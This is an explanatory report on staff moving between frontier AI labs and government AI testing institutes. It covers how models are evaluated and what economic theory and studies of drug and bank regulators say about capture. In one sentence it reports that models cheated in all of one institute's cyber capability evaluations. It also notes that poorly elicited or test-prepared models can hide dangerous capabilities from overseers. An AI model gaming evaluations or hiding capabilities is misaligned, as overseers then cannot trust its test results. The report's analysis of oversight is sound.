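# Staff movement between frontier AI labs and government overseers, and its effect on the quality of oversight

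## What overseers of frontier AI do and why their staff come from the labs

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments that want to test or regulate these models need people who know how they work, and many of those people are employed by the labs, which pay far more than a public body can. So staff move between the labs and government. Students of regulation call this movement, in either direction, the revolving door, and worry that it leads to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees instead of the public's. But an overseer that hired nobody from industry might not understand the models it was overseeing.

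Financial and drug regulators have exchanged staff with the firms they supervise for generations, and most of the careful research on how this affects oversight is about those regulators. Government testing of frontier models began only in 2023.

### What a test of a frontier model involves

Government testers try to get pre-deployment access, which lets them use a model before its public release, while the lab can still fix the problems they find. How much they can learn depends on the kind of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind each word it produces. White-box access lets the tester examine the whole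 system and train it further.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), asks for a "helpful only" copy of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also asks for a way to switch off other safeguards, the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and regular technical talks with the lab's own evaluators. Without these, a tester may measure how well the model refuses and miss what it could do if it complied. Someone in government has to know which copy to request and whether the lab's answers in those talks are complete, and a person who has worked in a lab has a head start. There may be little time to learn on the job. In 2025, for example, AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than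 a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Testers start from a particular route to harm. If the fear is that a novice could get help with a weapon, the prompts should read like a novice's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations. The quickest tests are large sets of questions, with a second model grading the answers against an expert's marking scheme. Agent tests give the model tools and a long task, such as finding text hidden on a target computer. In red-teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help out of the model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only other tools, such as internet search. AISI's 2024 scheme allowed a few days for automated tests and several weeks for the fullest studies, and a worrying result at one level triggered the next. Because release dates leave so little time, AISI wrote and reviewed its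 experiments, and even draft reports, before a model arrived.

The labs do not hold all of this expertise. Chemists, biologists and security specialists work elsewhere. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the British department that houses AISI, argued that only governments can test for some national-security dangers, because the tests require secret knowledge. The labs do have engineers who run such tests at scale. A serious evaluation needs a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to the model, and a lot of computing power. Much of that infrastructure is "rarely documented", AISI wrote when it published its own engineering methods in June 2026, and each new team builds it from scratch.

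Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, is the step that depends most on experience. A model that fails when asked a plain question may succeed when given a command line, a better prompt, or ten attempts with the best one counted. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) estimates that elicitation can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training, and describes the work as "part science, part craft". AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent could use changed its measured ability. A tester who elicits badly may report a dangerous model as harmless, and the report may show no sign of the error. Lab staff do this work every day, on models that outsiders see briefly or not at all.

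After a test is run, someone has to interpret the scores. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from AISI, warns that a software bug can make a task unsolvable, and that a pass rate cannot show how much better the model would do with more engineering effort. High scores can mislead too. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To check for either error, evaluators have to read long records of what the model did and know roughly what is normal. Official guidance is of limited help. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US national standards agency, NIST, covers analysis and reporting, but only for automated tests. The guidance issued in July by NAAIMES (2026), the international network of AI institutes, does not cover how to build a test or how to interpret the result.

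Finally, the testers write a report for the lab and the government, and part of it is sometimes made public. The report has to state how confident the testers are without including details that would help someone misuse the model. They also have to be able to defend it to the lab's engineers, who know the model better than they do.

The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the labs' staff and contractors, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Computing power is also a constraint, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that rigorous outside testing is confined to a handful of well-resourced organisations. AISI therefore hires from the same small pool of evaluators. In mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff from industry,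 universities and nonprofits. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team.

### Regulators, AI institutes and private evaluators

Regulators have legal powers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, can demand documents, sue firms and seek penalties. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The nearest equivalent for AI is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can require information from a model's developer, evaluate the model and impose fines. Much is still undecided, however. For example, the code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for labs to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access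 but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means.

An AI institute is a government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. Most have no power to compel or punish. DSIT stated at the outset that the British institute (AISI) "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give AISI binding functions. The minister answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and announced no new powers (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

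The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because, the Commerce Department explains, an executive order of September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. According to NIST's CAISSI page, the center is responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national-security risks.

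An institute that tests models by agreement with the labs depends on them in a way the FDA does not. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. A lab can lose patience with testers who waste its engineers' time, which is a reason to hire people the labs respect, but it can also lose patience with testers who find too many problems. An institute may therefore go easy on a lab to keep its access, even if none of its staff have worked for a lab or hope to. Anyone who claims that the revolving door made an institute lenient has to rule out this explanation.

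Private evaluators are companies and nonprofits that test models for the labs or for the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and describes such evaluators as dependent on company goodwill. The lab often chooses and pays the evaluator. American states have begun to pass laws on outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois act of July 2026 that requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, and a California act of September 2026 that lets the state approve verification bodies but does not require developers to use them. Private evaluators recruit from the same small pool as the labs and government institutes, so an official who leaves an institute can join an evaluator instead of a lab.

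### Four movements and four effects

People can move from a lab to government, usually for less money, or from government to a lab. A secondment is a temporary loan of an employee to another organisation, with a right to return, so a lab researcher seconded to an institute knows who their next employer will be. Part-time advisers keep their main job and advise government for some days a year, often as members of an advisory board. Not all advisers come from the labs. For example, AISI's board includes Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning pioneer who made his career in universities.

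Governments recruit from the labs to gain skill. These recruits know how to elicit a model's capabilities and how a lab makes decisions. Their colleagues learn some of this, but some is lost when they leave.

Critics fear that officials who hope for a job at a lab may be lenient to avoid offending it. Economists call this the rent-seeking hypothesis. The rival human capital hypothesis holds that such officials work harder to show their skill. At a regulator, leniency might mean a dropped case or a smaller fine. Testers at an institute have no cases to drop, and their leniency would be harder to spot. They might leave a line of attack untried or describe a finding more mildly in the summary. Evaluators can also become lenient without hoping for a job. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva about "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and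 lab employees, who share friends and ideas about which risks matter. Owning shares is a more obvious conflict of interest, and Kalkar and colleagues endorse the rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or their close family hold equity in it.

Information can leak in both directions when staff move between overseers and labs. Testers see unreleased models and hear about training methods, and a tester who later joins a rival lab could pass that knowledge on, even unintentionally. AISI said in 2024 that it gives each company and each pre-release test a code name and limits access to named groups of staff. Another safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which a former official may not take certain jobs or contact the old agency. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contractual version for outside evaluators who work inside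 the labs. Leaks from overseers to labs get less attention. AISI does not want to reveal its full testing methods to the labs, but a tester who goes to work for one knows those methods, and the lab could use them to prepare its model for the tests.

The last effect is the loss of experienced staff. An institute of a hundred or so technical people may have only two or three who know a given kind of test well. If one of them leaves the week a new model arrives, the test will be worse, even if everyone involved is honest.

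### Oversight quality and why it is hard to measure

Oversight quality here means how well an overseer finds real problems, reports them truthfully and gets them acted on. An overseer can do well on one part and badly on another, for example by finding a serious flaw and describing it accurately to a lab that then ignores it.

Counting an overseer's results does not measure its quality. Suppose a regulator inspects 100 firms. If 20 of them break the rules and inspectors catch a quarter of those, the regulator opens five cases. If only five firms break the rules and inspectors catch every one, it also opens five cases. In general the number of cases is

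C = N × v × p,

where N is the number of firms inspected, v the share that break the rules and p the chance that inspectors catch a firm that does. Outsiders see C and perhaps N. They do not see v or p, so a soft regulator and a well-behaved industry can produce the same statistics. Worse, the two hidden numbers are connected. When p rises, firms take more care and v falls, so a regulator that improves may open fewer cases than before.

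AI institutes produce even fewer results that outsiders can count. When a lab fixes a flaw before release, the public doesn't see it. If a report has no alarming findings, the model may be safe, the testers may have failed to draw out its capabilities, or the alarming findings may be secret. AISI wrote in November 2024 that it could not publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot judge whether its recent work is good.

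One part of oversight quality, how well evaluators find problems, can be tested directly. Forensic laboratories test their analysts on samples for which the organisers already know the correct answer. Kalkar and colleagues want the same for AI evaluators, with the test cases mixed into routine work where possible so that the evaluators do not know which cases are real. No organisation yet certifies evaluators in this way.

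In the meantime the evidence is indirect. Economic theory can show that an official with certain incentives would go easy on a future employer, but not how many officials do. Career counts record who left and where they went, but not how they behaved in office. Some studies compare the decisions of officials who later joined industry with those of colleagues who stayed, but selection makes the results hard to interpret. Industry may hire the ablest officials, and agencies may give those people the hardest cases, so a gap between the two groups need not come from anyone's hopes of an industry job.

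Changes in pay or exit rules give better evidence of causation, because they apply to all staff from a known date, whatever their ambitions. Researchers can compare behaviour before and after the change, or with behaviour at a similar agency that kept its old rules. But such changes are rare, and they often follow a scandal that would have altered behaviour anyway.

AI institutes are too new and too small for most of these methods. The available evidence consists of pay data, which bear on whether an institute can recruit and keep people, press and official accounts of particular moves, and whatever test results the institutes choose to publish. An account of a single move can show how a conflict of interest arose, but not that the case was typical. Comparisons between countries matter most to middle powers, states with real diplomatic and economic weight but no leading frontier lab. Such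 a state may decide to practise reliance, which means using another regulator's assessment in place of all or part of its own. Small countries have done this with medicines for years, although their drug regulators could refuse a product and today's AI institutes mostly cannot.

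## What economic theory predicts when officials can join the firms they oversee

Economists disagree about whether the prospect of an industry job makes an official softer or tougher. In most models, the effect depends on how much the job is worth and whether strict or lenient officials are more likely to get it.

### Stigler on industry and the state

The economics of regulatory capture starts with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and get it run mainly for their own benefit. The state can offer an industry subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and fixed prices. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

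The industry rewards politicians with votes and resources, including jobs. Stigler guessed that so many politicians are lawyers because every firm needs legal work and can send it to a congressman's practice, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor. Voters rarely resist, because each loses little and would need time to learn about the loss.

Stigler's statistical evidence was weak. States with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, and Stigler inferred that railways had pressed for weight limits where trucks competed with them. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, reply that sparsely populated states would have long hauls anyway and face less harm from heavy trucks. They also object that Stigler hardly distinguished legislators from officials and assumed that both act out of narrow self-interest, though some people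 join an agency because they believe in its mission. Still, Stigler ended with advice about officials. Stigler thought it was useless to preach to the commissioners who regulated the railways, and that reformers had to change the commission's political support and reward its members for something other than serving the railways. Later economists studied what happens when part of the reward is a job in the industry.

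### Why a job can work better than a bribe

A firm cannot sign a contract to reward a lenient official, so the official has to rely on its promise. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, work out when an official can reasonably believe that promise. In their model, one long-lived firm faces a succession of officials, each of whom examines a product and then leaves. An official who finds evidence that the product is unsafe can sometimes hide it, at a personal cost, but cannot invent evidence. The government approves the product unless the official reports a danger. The firm then decides what salary to offer the departing official.

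If a firm gives an official a well-paid job after a clean report, later officials can see that it rewards leniency. If it fails to do so, they see that too and report everything they find. A bribe has to stay secret, so a firm that already has its approval gains no reputation by paying one and has no reason to do so. Officials can learn the arrangement by watching where their predecessors went, without anyone discussing it, so investigators and whistleblowers have no explicit agreement to find.

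Let q be the chance that a product is unsafe, η the chance that the official cannot hide the evidence, G the firm's gain from approval, and δ the weight the firm gives to the next period compared with this one. Leniency is worth q(1 − η)G to the firm in an average period. The firm pays its premium after every clean report, honest or not. The largest premium it would rather pay than lose its reputation is

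x = δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη).

De Chiara and Schwarz illustrate the model with q = 0.5, η = 0.8, G = 20 and a cost of 0.5 to the official for hiding evidence. If δ is 0.9, the firm can credibly promise a premium of up to 2.8, far more than the official needs to be persuaded to hide evidence. If δ is 0.2, it can promise only 0.43, so the official reports honestly. The threshold is a δ of about 0.23. Rare contact has the same effect as impatience. If a firm with a δ of 0.9 per year met the agency only once every fifteen years, it would fall below the threshold and the official would report honestly.

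The government could pay officials a bonus for reporting dangers, or forbid all of them to join the industry. De Chiara and Schwarz often prefer a conditional ban, under which only officials who reported unfavourable evidence may join. This removes the reward for leniency and still lets some expertise reach industry. But a firm might then neglect safety so that its examiner finds a fault and is free to join. The rule also requires a clear line between favourable and unfavourable reports. It would be crude for AI testing, because a finding of no dangerous capability pleases the lab but may well be true, so the ban would fall on officials who happened to test the safer models.

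### How the same prospect can improve oversight

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gives two reasons why a government might want its officials to hope for industry jobs. Officials who study an industry to become employable also become better regulators, and those who want to display their ability may regulate more aggressively. The human capital hypothesis grew out of these arguments. Che also argues that hoping for a corrupt deal makes officials monitor harder, because they must first find something worth hiding. Some of these deals fail, and the public then benefits from the extra monitoring.

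Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, considers public utilities, where a company building a power station needs to trust that the regulator will not force down its prices once it has spent the money. Salant finds that the incentive to invest is minimal when managers and regulators serve terms that end together. Staggered terms and the possibility of regulators moving to the firm can strengthen that incentive, because each side's future then depends on how it behaves now. The argument for letting regulators join the firm is weaker for safety testing than for power stations, because the trust that encourages a company to invest could also discourage a tester from looking for faults.

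Zheng, a legal scholar, argues in *The revolving door* (2015) that officials can increase the industry's need for their services, whereas the capture and human capital theories treat that need as given. A regulator who expects to earn a living by helping firms comply gains when firms have more to comply with. Such an official may bring more cases, seek higher penalties, and prefer flexible standards and complex rules to simple ones with clear limits. Zheng offers this as a neglected possibility and does not argue that it is the main motive in every agency. *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door* (Brezis, 2017) formally models a related idea, in which former officials sell "bureaucratic capital" and the economy suffers although nobody breaks the law. Officials who write audit rules for AI, and might later work for an auditor, would have some reason to write them vaguely.

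### A small model of effort

Suppose an official chooses how much effort, e, to put into finding problems, where 0 is none and 1 is the most possible. The official picks the e that maximises

m·e − c·e²/2 + Δ·(p₀ + β·e).

Here m is the motive to do the job well and c the cost of effort, which rises faster the harder the official works. Δ is the pay gap between industry and government. The chance of an industry job is p₀ for an official who makes no effort, and β is how much full effort changes that chance. If firms want people who find problems, β is positive. If they want people who overlook them, it is negative. Setting the derivative to zero gives m − c·e + βΔ = 0, and so

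e* = (m + βΔ)/c.

With m = 10 and c = 20, the official's effort at various pay gaps is as follows.

| Pay gap Δ | Firms want diligence (β = +0.02) | Firms want leniency (β = −0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 400 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A bigger gap magnifies whichever effect already holds, so it does not in itself make officials lenient. The effect can be large even when β is small. In the table, full effort changes the chance of a job by only two percentage points, but at a gap of 200 this moves effort from 0.5 to 0.7 if effort raises the chance, or to 0.3 if it lowers it.

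The base chance p₀ drops out of the answer because an official who will get an industry job whatever happens has no reason to change how hard they work. An agency could therefore lose half its staff to the firms it oversees without the prospect of those jobs making anyone lenient.

β can also differ between firms. For example, an official might oversee firms A and B and hope to join A. If A dislikes scrutiny of itself but is impressed by good work elsewhere, β might be −0.02 for work on A and +0.02 for work on B. At a gap of 200, the official puts 0.3 into overseeing A and 0.7 into overseeing B. The average is 0.5, the same as for an official who doesn't want to join either firm, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the weaker oversight of A.

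### Who joins and who stays

Pay also affects who becomes an official. Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, model a market in which people choose between working for a bank or a financial regulator. They assume that public work gives people some satisfaction or training that a bank job does not.

In their example, an able worker succeeds at a task two times in three and a less able worker one time in three, whichever job they take. A success is worth 300 to a bank, so banks competing for staff pay able workers 200 and less able workers 100 on average. If workers value public work at 50, the regulator can hire them for 150 and 50. The able worker is twice as productive but costs the regulator three times as much. With 150 to spend, the regulator can hire one able worker and expect two-thirds of a useful report on average, or hire three less able workers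 and expect one. It therefore hires less able workers first, and hires able ones only if it has money left when no more less able workers are available.

A bigger budget does not close the skill gap, because the regulator spends it on more staff of the same kind. A boom in the industry makes hiring harder. Suppose the value of a success doubles to 600. Banks now pay able people 400 and less able people 200, and the regulator must pay 350 and 150, so the sum that used to cover three less able people covers one. Bond and Glode show that if a regulator employs able people, a boom draws them away first. Misbehaviour then rises, because fewer and less skilled regulators are watching more bankers.

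They conclude that hiring less able workers is an efficient use of a fixed budget. But they acknowledge that this assumes one kind of worker can substitute for another, which is doubtful in AI testing. Suppose one able tester has a two-in-three chance of drawing out a dangerous capability, and three weaker testers each have a one-in-three chance. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, slightly better than the able tester's 67%. But if they all fail for the same reason, such as not knowing a technique that lab engineers use every day, three weaker testers do little better than one, and the institute has to pay for a more able tester.

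Bond and Glode also model careers in which young people join the regulator partly to acquire skills, and those who succeed move to banks in mid-career. Because recruits value that prospect, the regulator can hire them for lower pay. They briefly sketch movement the other way too. If people who already have money care more about satisfaction in public work, some who grow rich in industry will finish their careers in government. That could explain why a well-paid lab researcher would accept an institute's salary.

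### What a cooling-off period changes

*Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions* (Brezis and Weiss, 1997) explains why a cooling-off period makes it more expensive for a firm to buy leniency by promising an official a job. The firm can promise more money to make up for the wait, but the longer the wait, the less likely the official is to end up in the job. The firm may go bankrupt or change its management, and the official may fall ill or get a better offer elsewhere. If that chance falls to one in two, the firm has to promise about twice the premium for the official to expect the same reward. The official's knowledge of the industry also fades during the wait, so the firm may get a less useful employee. If the wait is long enough, the firm spends more on buying leniency than it gains from it.

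A cooling-off period also reduces what honest officials can expect to gain from moving to industry. Suppose it halves the value of the pay gap in the small model, from 200 to 100. The lenient official's effort rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the ambitious official's falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Both move towards the effort they would make if industry jobs did not exist, so whether the rule helps depends on which kind of official the agency employs.

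The rule also makes recruitment harder. If p₀ is 0.2, the prospect of an industry job is worth about 43 to the ambitious official before the rule and about 21 after it. To attract the same person, the agency would have to make up the difference in salary. Otherwise it would have to do without them. Bond and Glode warn that closing the revolving door would raise the cost of hiring young regulators. Staff already in government may avoid restrictions too. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) describes American federal employees clustered just below the salary at which a restriction applies.

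Brezis and Weiss treat public pay and cooling-off periods as partial substitutes. A government can pay officials enough that they stay for a whole career, or it can pay less, expect them to leave and make them wait before joining industry. Higher pay costs taxpayers more, and a waiting period limits officials' choice of work. De Chiara and Schwarz add that a single waiting period for all agencies is unlikely to be best, since the right length depends on how much firms gain from leniency and how much officials' expertise is worth to industry.

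### Telling the two hypotheses apart

The human capital and rent-seeking hypotheses both predict that the hope of an industry job changes how officials behave, but they differ on which firms this affects and when.

| What to compare | Human capital hypothesis | Rent-seeking hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Future employer and other firms | The official is at least as tough on the future employer | The official is softer on the future employer |
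| Last months in office and earlier years | Effort holds up or rises as the official tries to impress | Leniency grows as a particular job comes into view |
| Years when industry hires heavily and years when it does not | Officials work harder when jobs are plentiful | Officials are softer when jobs are plentiful |
| Favourable decisions, checked years later | They hold up as well as those of colleagues who stayed | More of them turn out to be wrong |
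| Officials whom firms hire and those they pass over | Firms hire the most skilled | Firms hire those who gave them what they wanted |
| Before and after a longer cooling-off period | Effort falls | Leniency falls |

Researchers have tested several of these predictions on patent examiners, credit analysts and financial regulators, with mixed results. Each predicted pattern could also have another explanation. An official who wins tough settlements may have picked the easiest cases, a possibility that Ed deHaan, who studied SEC lawyers, raised in an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. In the same article, Ben Lourie, who studied stock analysts, asked why a company would hire someone with a low opinion of it. If a firm recruits only people who sincerely admire it, the former officials on its staff will have treated it kindly, though none of them did so to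 get a job. And if the ablest regulators leave during booms, when industry is hiring, as Bond and Glode predict, oversight gets worse even if nobody has become lenient.

Zheng's theory complicates this further, because it predicts that officials who want to increase demand for their services will look tough on everyone. Researchers would have to check whether the extra cases were sound and whether the rules had become more complicated than the problem required. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest a way to test why firms hire former officials. A rule against contacting the old agency should reduce hiring if firms want the officials' contacts, but make no difference if firms are showing current officials that leniency is rewarded.

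### Which assumptions fit frontier AI

Several conditions for capture are present in AI. Labs release new models often, so they deal with the testers repeatedly, and the field is small enough that everyone knows who went where. A tester can hide a danger by not looking for it, so the cost of concealment in De Chiara and Schwarz's model would be close to zero. But the firm may also gain little from a clean report. Most institutes cannot block a release, so their approval brings a lab reputation and perhaps less attention from politicians, whereas the FDA's approval lets a drug company sell its product. Labs would have more reason to buy leniency if governments gave the institutes power over releases.

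AI also fits some of the assumptions behind the human capital hypothesis. Labs test their own models and need people who are good at finding faults. They talk to government testers directly and read reports the public never sees, so they can tell who is skilled. Finding a serious flaw the lab had missed may be the best way for a tester to show they are worth hiring, and for that person β is positive.

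The small number of labs weakens this argument. A lawyer at the SEC can be harsh on banks and then join a law firm that defends them, because the firm wants the lawyer's knowledge of the SEC and does not mind whom the lawyer has annoyed. AI has few employers like that. Private evaluators could become such employers, but for now they also depend on the labs' goodwill. A tester who falls out with one of the three or four leading labs loses a large part of the market for their skills.

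Competition between labs might improve oversight or weaken it. De Chiara and Schwarz model a single firm and leave this question open, but they note that a firm might want officials to report truthfully on its rivals. A tester hoping to join one lab could then be diligent about the others, like the official overseeing firms A and B. But an official who does not yet know which lab will make an offer has a reason to please all of them, and would be equally soft on every lab. The most obvious test for rent-seeking, which compares how officials treat their future employer and other firms, would then find no difference. To detect that kind of leniency, an institute would have to compare its testers with people who do not want to work for a lab, or give its testers models whose dangers it already knows.

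## How many officials move, where they go and what employers gain

Distinguishing diligent officials from lenient ones requires evidence about their decisions. Most researchers have started with where officials worked before and after government, which is easier to observe. They usually rely on online CVs and government directories, and the percentages they report depend heavily on which officials they include and what they count as industry.

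### Drug and health regulators

In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, published a letter in *The BMJ* about FDA staff who had reviewed new drugs for cancer and blood diseases. They took the names of 55 reviewers from the FDA's reviews of drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. In the winter of 2015–16 they looked up the reviewers in health department staff records, on LinkedIn, on company websites and in PubMed, a database of medical papers (Mezher, *FDA and the Public Interest*, 2016).

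Bien and Prasad found that 29 of the 55 still worked at the FDA, two of them with a second post elsewhere, and that 26 had left. The medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network reports that 15 of those who left had worked for the drug industry. Ten had taken jobs in it and seven had consulted for it, including two who had done both. Three others had gone elsewhere, and Bien and Prasad could not trace the remaining eight.

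Depending on the group one starts from, the same 15 people make up anything from a quarter to most of it.

| Group | Moved to industry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 reviewers | 15 | 27% |
| All 55, if the eight untraced people also joined industry | 23 | 42% |
| The 26 who left | 15 | 58% |
| The 18 leavers whose later work is known | 15 | 83% |

The 27% figure is the best guide to how many reviewers eventually took industry jobs, but it is a minimum, because some of those still at the FDA in 2016 will have moved to industry later.

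More seriously, Bien and Prasad's sample includes only people who had worked on approvals, because the FDA keeps its reviews of rejected drugs secret, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. They therefore could not check whether companies preferred to hire reviewers who had approved their drugs.

Prasad told KFF that cancer reviewers have a lot of room for judgement. Many cancer trials measure whether a tumour shrinks, which does not always mean that patients live longer, and a reviewer who hopes to join industry might give a company the benefit of the doubt. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, replied that so many people check each decision that one lenient reviewer would have little effect. A list of 55 careers is not enough to show which of them is right. Sharfstein also said that former staff help companies submit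 complete applications.

Kanter and Carpenter (2023), in *The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation*, counted appointees instead of career scientists. They used the Plum Book, a list of appointed federal posts that the US government publishes every four years, to identify 807 people who held such posts in the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA. Lincoln, in *Study counts U.S. healthcare regulators in 'revolving door' with private industry*, reports that they traced what 95% of these people did in the two years before and after their appointment. Between 2004 and 2020, 15% came straight from private industry and 32% went into it when they left.

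The rates varied a lot between offices. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 8% of appointees came from industry and 54% left for it. In the office of the deputy secretary, who runs the department from day to day, 53% left for industry. The FDA did not stand out, although it deals with new technology more than most health agencies. Carpenter inferred that companies may be paying for knowledge of policy as much as for technical or regulatory skill. If the same is true in AI, labs may be as keen to hire officials who write AI policy as those who test models.

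Appointees often lose their posts when the presidency changes hands, so many would be looking for work whatever their plans had been. In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) traced the careers of people who had headed 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. They found that senior officials were 86% more likely to move between government and the private sector after a change in the president's party. About 69% of the agency heads had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64% did so afterwards. Many were returning to it, and those with earlier private-sector experience were more than twice as likely as the others to work there after stepping down. The paper gives its sample as roughly 500 people in one place and 1,338 in another, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

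### Banks and their regulators

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a far larger sample. From a professional networking site, they collected the CVs of 34,064 people who had at some time worked for an American banking regulator. About 60% had worked for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. For comparison, they collected the same number of CVs from people who had worked at the same firms but never for a regulator.

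The online CVs that Lucca and colleagues collected in 2013 underrepresent older people, because retired people were unlikely to have a profile and younger people were more likely to post one. The search also picked up some people who had worked for the bank regulators but never examined a bank.

Outside recessions, about 3.5% of the people in the sample left a regulator for the private sector in a typical year of the 1990s, and about 3% in the 2000s. Roughly 3% a year moved the other way. The percentages are of the whole sample, which includes people who had already left, so a serving regulator's chance of leaving in a given year was higher. Even so, regulators moved less than other workers. Excluding students and people without work, about 9% of the sample moved between regulators and private firms each year in either direction, while about 20% of the comparison group changed jobs.

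More regulators left when the economy was growing, as Bond and Glode's model predicts. The model also predicts that a boom draws away the most able people first, but the evidence for this is weaker. Lucca and colleagues used postgraduate degrees as a rough measure of ability and found that booms did not increase departures among regulators with these degrees any more than among other regulators. Those with postgraduate degrees did leave sooner in both good times and bad, staying about two years less than others. The median stay was six years.

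Stays also became shorter. About 88% of people who joined a regulator in 1988 remained for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined in 2008. Some of this fall may reflect gaps in the data, because online CVs may omit short jobs from decades ago, which would make early stays look longer than they were. If the later rate is right and an AI institute had similar turnover, 36% of recruits would leave within three years, whether or not any of them had been lenient.

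Lucca and colleagues then tested the idea that banks reward lenient regulators with jobs, which they call quid pro quo. If this were happening, fewer people should leave regulators when enforcement is heavy. To measure enforcement, they counted the harshest public orders that regulators issued in each state and year, such as orders to stop a practice or the withdrawal of deposit insurance. Departures were somewhat higher when enforcement was heavy, and arrivals were much higher. The statistical link between enforcement and arrivals was about six times as strong as the link with departures.

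They read this as evidence of "regulatory schooling", in which people join a regulator when rules are changing and enforcement is active, learn how the rules work, and then sell that knowledge to banks that need it. As in the human capital hypothesis, banks are paying for skill. But Zheng's worry about needlessly complex rules applies here too, so the public may lose even if this explanation is correct.

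Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve", with good reason. The number of orders depends on banks' behaviour as well as examiners' strictness. Comparing states within the same year removes the effect of national booms and slumps, but a state whose banks are in trouble will still have more orders and more banks looking to hire help. Totals can also hide individual behaviour. Suppose 95 of an agency's 100 examiners are strict, and five go easy on a bank they hope to join. The agency will issue plenty of orders, and the five will leave during a period of heavy enforcement. The totals would fit the regulatory schooling view, even though those five did what the quid pro quo view predicts.

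### What firms gain from hiring former officials

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at American financial firms who had worked for the SEC, the Federal Reserve or one of four other financial regulators. The number of such executives per firm rose by 24% between 2001 and 2015, or about 1.5% a year. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, report that Shive and Forster's sample contained 994 listed firms, 31% of which had at least one former regulator on the board or among the senior executives.

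Shive and Forster also measured how much a firm's share price moved, relative to the industry average, on the day it announced the hire. The average gain was 0.6%, which is $60 million for a firm worth $10 billion. The gain was 0.8% for board members and the top three executives, while other changes among the top three executives brought no gain on average. The hires also earned more than comparable executives, so investors apparently thought them worth the extra pay.

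That return is an estimate of how much the news changed investors' expectations of the firm's future profits. It does not measure what the official had done in office. Investors might expect the new executive to manage risk better, know whom to call at the agency, or win the firm gentler treatment. They might also take the hire as good news about the firm, because someone who knows how regulators judge banks was willing to join it. Any of these would raise the share price, but only some would harm the public.

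The share-price return is especially weak evidence that firms are paying for past favours. If investors already knew that an official had helped the firm, the share price would reflect the benefit before the hire was announced, and the new salary would only be a cost. The price could still rise if investors first learned of the favour through the hire, or if they expected the hire to encourage leniency among officials still in office, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model.

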